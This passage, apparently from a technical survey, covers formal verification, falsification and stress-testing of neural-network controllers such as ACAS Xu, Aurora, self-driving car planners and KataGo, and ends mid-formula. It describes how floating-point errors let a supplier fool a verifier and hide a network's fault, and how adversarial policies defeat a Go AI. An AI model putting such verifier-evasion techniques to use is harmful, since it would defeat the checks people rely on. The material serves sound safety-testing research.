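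Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried faster aircraft. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded controller safe in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision using the original networks.

They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes converged during the run, as in the collision at 964 feet per second, the average was 0.07, and no collision in 150 million simulations involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. But random simulation is a weak baseline, and a guided search like the one Lee and colleagues used on the related ACAS X system might have done better.

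The collisions are compatible with the Reluplex proofs. The first property in the table, for example, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its formal version covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second for both aircraft. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If they are at the same altitude, the correct advice comes far too late. The collisions described above also fall outside the property's range of speeds, so the proof does not apply to them.

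Both studies used an early prototype, so neither describes a system in service.

### Copying the network for each step

A grid would not work for a controller with 30 inputs, since even ten values per input would give 10³⁰ cells. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) instead build a formula with one copy of the network per step. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, uses bounded model checking to look for violations and k-induction to prove that none exist, with Marabou as the solver.

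Their main example is Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Sending too fast delays or loses data, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's 30 inputs are three measurements from each of its last ten decisions. Two of the measurements describe delays, and the third, the *sending ratio*, compares how fast data leaves the sender with how fast it arrives. The network has a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output. Aurora raises the sending rate if the output is positive and lowers it if negative.

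At each step, Aurora drops its three oldest measurements and adds three new ones. The formula therefore requires 27 inputs to match between neighbouring copies of the network. The new measurements can take any values that meet the tester's conditions. A formula for two steps has 33 separate inputs and 96 ReLUs, and one for five steps has 42 inputs and 240 ReLUs.

The first property, a liveness property, was that Aurora must eventually raise its rate if network conditions stay excellent. Amir and colleagues used the solver to search for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never raises its rate. For k = 2, the solver proved in a few seconds that no such sequence exists. This result is stronger than the original property because it guarantees that Aurora raises its rate within two steps if conditions stay excellent.

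The second property was that Aurora must eventually lower its rate in poor conditions, defined here as data leaving at least twice as fast as it arrives while delays remain low. The proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Each extra copy can multiply the number of cases by up to 2⁴⁸, but the two properties also differ, so the extra copies may not explain the whole increase in time.

A third property did not hold. Aurora should never lower its rate right after ten excellent sets of measurements, but the earlier whiRL 1.0 had found inputs for which it does. Amir and colleagues then used whiRL 2.0 to prove a limit on how large this unwanted reduction can be. The tool repeatedly halves the range of possible limits. For example, if some input produces an output of −0.25 or lower but none produces −0.5 or lower, the tool next checks whether any input produces −0.375 or lower. The search took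 a few seconds. An engineer can use the limit to decide whether the fault is serious enough to require retraining.

They also trained several new versions of Aurora. These earned about the same reward in training as the original but differed in when they failed to slow down. For some versions, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and for others, on the sending ratios themselves.

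Amir and colleagues tested two other controllers:

- **Pensieve** chooses the resolution of streamed video. They proved in about 20 minutes that it lowers the resolution before the end of a video if downloads are slow. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The matching property for fast downloads was already known to fail.
- **DeepRM** assigns computing jobs to a cluster. Earlier work had found cases where it tries to start a job although no resources are free. Amir and colleagues proved that when all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. The known violations were therefore its normal behaviour in this situation.

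The solver can assign any measurements within the stated conditions, so these proofs do not depend on the accuracy of a network simulator. However, a violating trajectory may contain a series of measurements that no real network would produce.

Some researchers use verification results to repair the controller. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, alternate between training and verification. When a property fails, their tool measures by how much and adjusts the rewards for the next round of training. It repeats this process until it can prove every property.

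### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat the network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. A neuron that adds these three numbers can therefore have different outputs, depending on the order in which the processor adds them.

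Solvers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in the Reluplex solver because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct.

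Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors can make a proof false in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they adjusted images until a verifier that was supposed to be exact only just certified that no small change could alter how a network classified them. They then found changes within the certified limits that did alter the classification. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong answers, so a network's supplier could in principle hide a fault from whoever checks it.

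The attack used images at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so it is weak evidence about properties that hold by a wide margin. One safeguard is therefore to prove a slightly stricter property than necessary, for example that y stays below 0.99 when the real limit is 1. This helps only if the margin is larger than the combined rounding errors of the solver and the network, which somebody has to calculate.

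Another answer is to include rounding in the proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the yearly contest for tools that check single decisions. One entrant, PyRAT, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding. Katz and colleagues had suggested either repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic or producing a proof that a separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but a proof would still have to describe the deployed network's arithmetic correctly.

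Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the network instead of reasoning about its equations. The result may still depend on the computer. In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another.

The organisers therefore scored the contest twice, the second time accepting a violation if it came within a millionth of breaking the property. This raised the number of answers marked incorrect from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had none under either rule. Each tool completed more than 1,000 checks, so few of its answers were marked incorrect, but a user who relies on a single proof cannot tell whether that proof is wrong.

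### How large a network can verifiers handle?

ACAS Xu is still part of the competition. Some of its 186 checks originally took days, and the tools now get 116 seconds for each. The best tools now rely mainly on calculating bounds for all the neurons on graphics processors, rather than on the simplex method. They split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, as in the boat example. In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082.

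The largest network in the contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools are less powerful than that size suggests, because the checks concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, which leave many of the neurons in the same state. A network's inclusion in the contest also doesn't mean that the tools can solve every check on it.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. Their *attention* layers multiply variables by each other, so these layers can't be split into a few linear pieces the way a ReLU can. The contest's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

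The contest also has a text benchmark, with tasks such as detecting when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The tools verify only the small network. If the language model converts an unusual sentence into numbers outside the checked region, the proof does not cover that sentence.

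*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The tools follow a whole set of states forward in time through the network and the physics. At each step they enclose the result in a slightly larger shape that is easier to calculate with. This is a form of abstraction, and the extra space it adds can build up over time.

One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in 7 and could not settle the other 2. In one of those 2, a network with two layers of 256 neurons steers a spacecraft for 40 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosing shape grew too large to be useful.

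The way a controller is trained can greatly change how long verification takes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained to tolerate disturbances. The result also depends on the assumptions. In one scenario with VerticalCAS, a related aircraft system that advises climbing or descending, CORA proved safety for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation for one who always chooses the worst.

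The table compares some of these networks with Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot released in 2025. The figures for Aurora and the spacecraft controller are calculated from their layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools check |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | about 1,500 | up to 5 decisions in a row |
| Text classifier | about 4,000 | one decision |
| ACAS Xu (each network) | about 13,000 | one decision |
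| Spacecraft controller | about 68,000 | 40 decisions, not settled by CORA |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | one decision |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one decision, close to a given image |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | not in either competition |

Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It also runs once for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a formula for a 500-word answer would need more than 500 copies of the model, compared with five copies of a tiny network in Aurora's longest proof. For an agent, the formula would also have to describe the environment. A property such as "the score for a left turn is lowest" is a simple inequality between outputs, but nobody can write "deletes a file without a current backup" as an inequality between token probabilities.

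## Guided search for failures in simulators

A simulator can run a controller that is far too large for an SMT solver to analyze, but it computes only one run at a time. *Guided search* tries to find failures within a limited number of runs by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. To do this, it needs a way to tell which of two runs came closer to breaking the rule when neither broke it.

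### Turning a property into a number

Engineers often write properties for cars, engines and aircraft in *signal temporal logic*, which adds "always" and "eventually", with time limits, to ordinary logic. A formula in this language is true or false for a given run, but it also has a numerical value, the *robustness*. A positive value means that the run satisfied the property, a negative one means that it broke it, and the size is the margin. Four rules are enough to calculate it:

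- For a comparison such as v < 120, the robustness is the margin, 120 − v.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

One benchmark concerns five cars driving in a line. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds. A version short enough to work by hand covers six measurements, one per second. At each of seconds 0 to 3, the gap must reach 15 either then or within the next two seconds. Here is an invented run:

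| Second | Gap | Gap − 15 | Largest margin from now to two seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | −3 | – |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | – |

The last column is the value of "eventually". "Always" takes the smallest number in that column, so the robustness of the run is 1. The run satisfies the property, and would still satisfy it if every gap shrank by less than 1.

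The low values in the last column both come from the gap of 16 at second 2. Suppose the search changes the first car's throttle slightly, and that gap shrinks to 14.5 while the others stay the same. The last column becomes 3, −0.5, −0.5 and 2, so the robustness is −0.5 and the run violates the property. A "pass" result for the first run would not have shown how close it was to a violation.

A falsification tool describes the input by a few numbers, such as the throttle position in each five-second interval. It runs the simulator, calculates the robustness and uses an optimiser to choose the next input, repeating until the robustness falls below zero or the budget runs out.

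Mixing units can misdirect the optimiser. A benchmark for an automatic gearbox requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. This holds if the engine exceeds 3,000 or the car stays slow enough, so the robustness is the larger of the two margins. If the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 30, the margins are 500 and 5. The robustness is therefore 500, and small changes in the car's speed give the optimiser no signal.

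### Falsification tools in competition

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition has a falsification category as well as the one for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven established tools with random sampling. Most tools had ten attempts at each property, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeeded and how many simulations the successful ones took on average.

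| Property | Random sampling | ForeSee | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 of 10 (8) | 7 of 10 (136) | 10 of 10 (2) |
| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 (406) | 10 of 10 (5) |
| Gearbox property from the previous example | 10 of 10 (74) | 10 of 10 (57) | 10 of 10 (7) |
| Gap between cars 4 and 5 keeps recovering to 8 and stays there for 5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 (477) | 10 of 10 (177) |

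Random sampling did well where violations were common. On the first property, it needed fewer simulations than every tool except FReaK. On the second, it found no violations in 15,000 simulations, and ATheNA found none either, although its developers had given it a hand-written hint to keep the throttle high and the brake low.

ForeSee handles mixed units by working on one part of the formula at a time. FReaK is closer to the methods in the previous sections. It fits a simple mathematical model to the first few simulations, encodes the model and the property as one optimisation problem, and solves for the run with the lowest robustness. Then it tries that run's inputs on the simulator. If the property still holds, FReaK uses the new data to improve the model and repeats the process.

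A search that finds no failures can make an unsafe system look safe. In one test, a neural network controlled the pressure in a simulated steam condenser, and several tools searched for ways to push the pressure outside its limits. FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool that tried failed in all ten.

The organisers also replayed the reported violations with a separate program where they could. This program did not confirm some of the violations reported by FalCAuN, which samples signals only at fixed times and can miss what happens in between.

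### The most likely failure

Falsification accepts any input in the permitted range, however odd. *Adaptive stress testing* also takes into account how probable the input is. It treats disturbances in the environment, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements, as the actions of a second decision-maker that works against the controller. In the backup example, this second decision-maker would choose when colleagues edit their files.

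The method needs a probability model p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. The search then solves this problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

subject to sₙ being a failure

Lee and colleagues turn the problem into a reward that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise:

- Each step before the end earns log p(x | s), which is closer to zero for more likely disturbances.
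- A run that ends in failure earns a constant that is zero or more.
- A run that ends without failure earns −d, where d measures how far it was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the highest total is the most likely. Suppose a pedestrian walks straight on with probability 0.9 at each of three steps and turns towards the car with probability 0.1. A collision that takes one turn has probability 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081 and a total of about −2.5. A collision that takes two turns has a total of −4.7. If the pedestrian never turns and the car passes 5 metres away, the total is −0.3 − 5 = −5.3.

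The penalty for a clean run has to be large. If the clean run missed by only 3 metres, it would score −3.3, which is more than the two-turn collision scores. The self-driving car studies below therefore subtract at least another 10,000 from the score of any run without a collision.

Until the search finds a first failure, the distance d serves the same purpose as robustness. After that, falsification tools usually look for the lowest robustness, which favors more severe crashes, while adaptive stress testing ignores severity and searches for a more likely crash.

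Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum. The limit also applies to each failure separately, so a thousand different failures with a probability of one in a million each could have a total probability of one in a thousand.

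### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues had to test aircraft software that came as a compiled program and whose internal state they could not observe. Their search therefore controls only the *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

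*Monte Carlo tree search* organises these sequences as a tree. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the point that a sequence of seeds leads to. One round works as follows:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows branches it has already tried, or occasionally adds a new seed.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a point that is not in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. **Rollout.** From the new node it picks seeds at random until the run ends.
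4. **Update.** It adds up the rewards and adjusts the average for every branch on the path.

In the first step, the search chooses the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. With c = 100, as in the aircraft study, and 100 visits to the node, a branch with an average of −60 after 20 tries scores −60 + 48 = −12. A branch with an average of −90 after only 4 tries scores −90 + 107 = 17, so the search takes that one, although its average is worse.

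There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one every time and never learn anything about the old ones. It therefore adds a branch to a node only while the node has fewer than 0.5 · N^0.85 branches, where N is the number of visits to that node. The limit is about 25 branches after 100 visits. The search also stores the best complete run it has seen, since that run often comes from a random rollout and would otherwise be lost.

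### Near misses in ACAS X

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large aircraft. This version tells pilots to climb, descend or stay level, unlike the ACAS Xu networks in the Reluplex proofs, which advise turns. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later ones. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

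Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, they found near collisions in 25 of 100. These figures are not failure rates, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then steered them towards a near collision. The search may also have missed possible near collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

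Given the same computing time on a laptop, tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits.

The runs were more useful to the developers than the counts. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. Other cases occurred only after a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction, which Lee and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice.

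The three-aircraft search found a design problem. The systems coordinate in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so none of them moved out of the way. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that one system handles and the other does not. This *differential* version runs two simulators with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. It rewards a failure in the first and penalises a failure in the second. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each:

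| System that fails | System that copes | Runs with a near collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The difference agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The simulations are much better evidence of the reduction in risk, but the search showed where ACAS X is weaker. It alerts pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alarms but leaves less time if an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

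### Deep reinforcement learning and the crosswalk

Tree search learns about one starting position at a time and treats every seed as unrelated to the others. A neural network can learn to apply similar disturbances in similar situations. In *deep reinforcement learning*, the network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs an average disturbance, and the solver draws the actual disturbance from a bell curve centered on that average. After each batch of runs, the solver adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to better results than expected more likely.

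Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared the two solvers in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), using a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The solver controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Both solvers caused collisions in all three scenarios. In this table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision. The figures for tree search leave out the small sensor errors that it could not remove.

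| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian close to the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −104 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues state that deep learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. They multiply the tree-search average by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the figure holds only for the first and third scenarios. Per run, as shown in the table, deep learning used about one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many steps as tree search in those two scenarios, and far more in the second. The better evidence for deep learning is that it found a more likely collision than tree search in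 every scenario.

The second scenario exposed a fault in the car, which did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. This left it almost no time to brake for somebody who walked straight across. The fix is to make the car detect and respond to pedestrians who are still off the road. In the other two scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, and the designers had nothing to fix.

The search also has to cover different starting conditions. The crosswalk scenario has five starting values, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. Splitting each value into two ranges gives 32 combinations, and splitting each into three gives 243. Each combination would need its own search. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) instead trained a single network on starting values drawn from the whole space. The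 network takes the starting values and its own previous action as input, so it doesn't need the simulator's internal state.

At the midpoints of the 32 combinations, this network caused a collision in 25 cases, compared with 21 for tree search and 29 or 30 for separately trained networks. The single network's collisions were more likely on average, and it caused a collision in all 32 combinations when it could start anywhere within each one. Its most likely collision did not start at a midpoint, so searching only the midpoints would have missed it.

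### Searches that repeat themselves

A search that maximises a single reward may find only one kind of failure, because it isn't rewarded for finding others. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it, so no change to the car could have prevented the failure.

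Their first remedy adds a bonus for being different. It cuts each path into the same number of segments, finds the midpoint of each and measures the average distance to the matching points of earlier failures. With the same number of search rounds, the results were more varied:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
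| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The other remedy, used by Corso and colleagues, is to count a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* for more than a set share of the run. These formal driving rules include safe distances and how hard a car must brake once a situation becomes dangerous. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the original search mostly produced collisions that were not the car's fault. With the new definition, the car was at fault in every recorded collision, and in most of them it had behaved improperly for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

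Both remedies depend on human judgement. Two paths can be far apart on the map and still have the same cause. If the driving rules don't cover some kind of bad driving, the search will now miss it too.

### KataGo after its repairs

In a game, the disturbances to a player are its opponent's moves. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one particular player fail. It needs no probability model, because any legal move is allowed.

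Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a version of tree search that uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Their policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

The policy did not play Go well. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the policy's own groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until the ring was lost. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

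The obvious response is to train KataGo on such positions. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and trained a new attacker against each:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the trick to its training. The new attacker won 91% of its games.
- The team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The next attacker won 81%.
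- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The attacker won 78%.

The defences helped against the attacks they were built for. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples without learning to defend against the ring in general. Resisting known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, and testers need to run the search again on the repaired system.

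Go is an extreme case because the attacker can play moves that no sensible opponent would choose. The 97% figure comes from games against an opponent that specializes in beating KataGo, whose failure rate against ordinary players is far lower.

### When the reward gives no direction

Guided search depends on a signal that changes as a run gets closer to failure. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning already have a reward, and many tools look for failures where it is low. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested what happens when the controller is so good that nearly every run earns a high reward.

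They trained four controllers, one each to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive an underpowered car up a hill and make a humanoid robot walk. Each failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. A test sets only the starting condition, such as the initial angle of the pole, and nothing disturbs the run after that. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

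| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz (guided mainly by reward) | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz (guided mainly by reward) | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD (guided mainly by reward) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On the pole task, the guided tools were three to five times slower than random testing. Every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward could not guide the search, and the tools concentrated their tests in small areas for no good reason. On the spacecraft task, the reward was misleading because some safe landings earn little. On the car task, the failures lie in the middle of a low-reward region, and MDPFuzz found one after only 96 tests, though that count appears to leave out the 2,000 preparatory runs it needed first.

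Lin and colleagues propose *Prior Random Testing*, which ignores the reward. The tester states which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as a fast-moving cart. The method then spreads its tests evenly but tries those conditions first. If earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would typically place each new test as far as possible from existing ones, with the next near 1 and the one after that near 0.5.

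The tester's guess about where failures occur can be wrong. Lin and colleagues expected the car to fail most often from a standstill at the bottom of the valley, but the failures clustered further up the slope. Their method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing. On the humanoid, with 47 starting values, its advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant. They also measured only the number of tests needed to find the first failure, so a tool that starts slowly scores no better for finding many related failures afterwards.

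### Language models that write the search

A language model may understand a task well enough to work out what would make it harder. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) give a model a test scenario and the results of earlier tests, and ask it for a harder scenario. The model is good at large changes but poor at small ones. For example, when asked for a number between 0 and 100, it tends to choose 50 over 51.7. Their system therefore uses random changes to refine scenarios that already look promising. On five benchmarks, the system found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and the failures were varied.

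In this system the model proposes tests, but people designed the search around it. In *Triggering the Inevitable* (Girma, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, a language model agent writes the search program itself. The thesis studies robots that combine continuous movement with discrete steps, where a failure may occur only once in 100 million runs. The agent receives the simulated environment's documentation and a description of the failure. It writes a program to trigger the failure, runs it, reads the results and revises the program.

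Girma tested the finished programs in three environments with 15 random seeds. They caused the failure on the first run every time, as did a comparison program with direct access to the simulator's code. A language model that had to write its program in one attempt, without running it, never triggered the failure in an environment with a conveyor belt, where timing matters. It had the same description of the failure, so the difference in results was due to the feedback from running the program.

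The average of one run per failure leaves out the effort of writing the program. Girma treats this as a one-time effort, which the agent made up for within one seed on the conveyor belt and within five in an environment with blocks. The sample is also small. By the same calculation as for the clean test jobs, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a program that misses up to 18% of the time. The seeds vary the circumstances of a known failure, so they don't test whether the agent could find a failure that nobody had described to it.

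## Estimating how often controllers fail

A violating trajectory found by a guided search shows that the system can fail but not how often, because the search chose the disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. A simulated car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, a figure that measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions. When the errors were drawn from their stated distribution, 2,000 runs produced no collisions, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 670.

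To estimate how often failures occur from such runs, the tester has to record how much the search changed the probability of each run and correct for it. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each run a weight.

### The importance sampling estimator

Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the reference distribution, and let F(τ) be 1 if τ violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability P is the total probability of all violating trajectories:

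P = Σ p(τ) · F(τ)

Direct sampling, or *Monte Carlo* sampling, draws trajectories from p and counts the failures. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ) / q(τ)] · F(τ)

This is the average of w(τ) · F(τ) over trajectories drawn from q, where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ) is the *importance weight*. The tester therefore runs n trajectories from the proposal and calculates

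P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(τᵢ) · F(τᵢ)

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals P. This holds if the proposal gives a non-zero probability to every violating trajectory that is possible under p.

The method works on a black box because the controller's behaviour contributes the same factor to p and q, which cancels. The weight is then the product of the ratios for the disturbances at each step. The pedestrian from the previous section turns towards the car with probability 0.1 at each step. If q raises this probability to 0.5, a three-step path with one turn has the weight (0.9/0.5) · (0.9/0.5) · (0.1/0.5) = 0.648.

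Estimation is much harder for long runs. Over 100 steps, a typical run from this proposal has 50 turns and a weight below 10⁻²². Real pedestrians would make about ten turns, which almost never happens under the proposal. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* points out that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs unless the proposal is well designed.

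### The backup example with weights

The backup agent fails in the 1 job out of 10,000 where an edit falls between backup and deletion. With direct sampling, the *relative standard error* (the typical error as a share of the true rate) is

√((1 − P) / (n · P))

Getting this down to 10% takes about 1,000,000 jobs, of which about 100 fail.

Now suppose the simulator makes the edit in half of all jobs. Each job with an edit fails and has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The other jobs have a weight of about 2, but they don't fail, so they add nothing to the sum. On average the estimate is 0.5 · 0.0002 = 0.0001, the true rate. The estimate varies only with the share of jobs that get an edit, so its relative standard error is 1/√n for n jobs, or 10% for 100 jobs.

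If the simulator made the edit in every job, each weight would be 0.0001 and a single job would give the exact answer. In general, an ideal proposal draws only violating trajectories, in proportion to their real probability, so every weight equals P. Building it requires already knowing P, so practical methods approximate it.

In this example, every edit leads to a failure, so the tester could have calculated the failure rate from the edit rate without sampling. Sampling is worthwhile when the tester knows how often the disturbances occur but not which combinations of them the controller can handle.

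### Missed failure routes

Suppose the archive disk also loses a backup just before the deletion in 3 jobs out of 10,000. The true failure rate is then 0.0004. The tester hasn't thought of this, so the proposal makes edits common but leaves disk failures at their real rate.

A test of 1,000 jobs has an 86% chance of including no disk failures in jobs without an edit. The estimate is then about 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate, and its apparent standard error is only 3%. In the other 14% of tests, at least one job without an edit has a disk failure. One such job, with a weight of about 2, adds 0.002 to the estimate, making it about five times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because the occasional large overestimates balance the many underestimates, but a company that runs the test once will probably underestimate the failure rate.

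A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, calculated here over the failing runs:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. It is 500 for 500 failures with equal weights, but adding one disk failure with a weight of 2 lowers it to 1.1, which shows that a single run dominates the result. In the 86% of tests where this disk failure never appears, the effective sample size stays at about 500. A low value therefore indicates a bad proposal, but a high value is no evidence that the proposal covers every route to failure.

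An upper bound can allow for failures that the sample missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the reference distribution. With this *defensive mixture*, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with confidence 1 − β,

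P ≤ P̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / n) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

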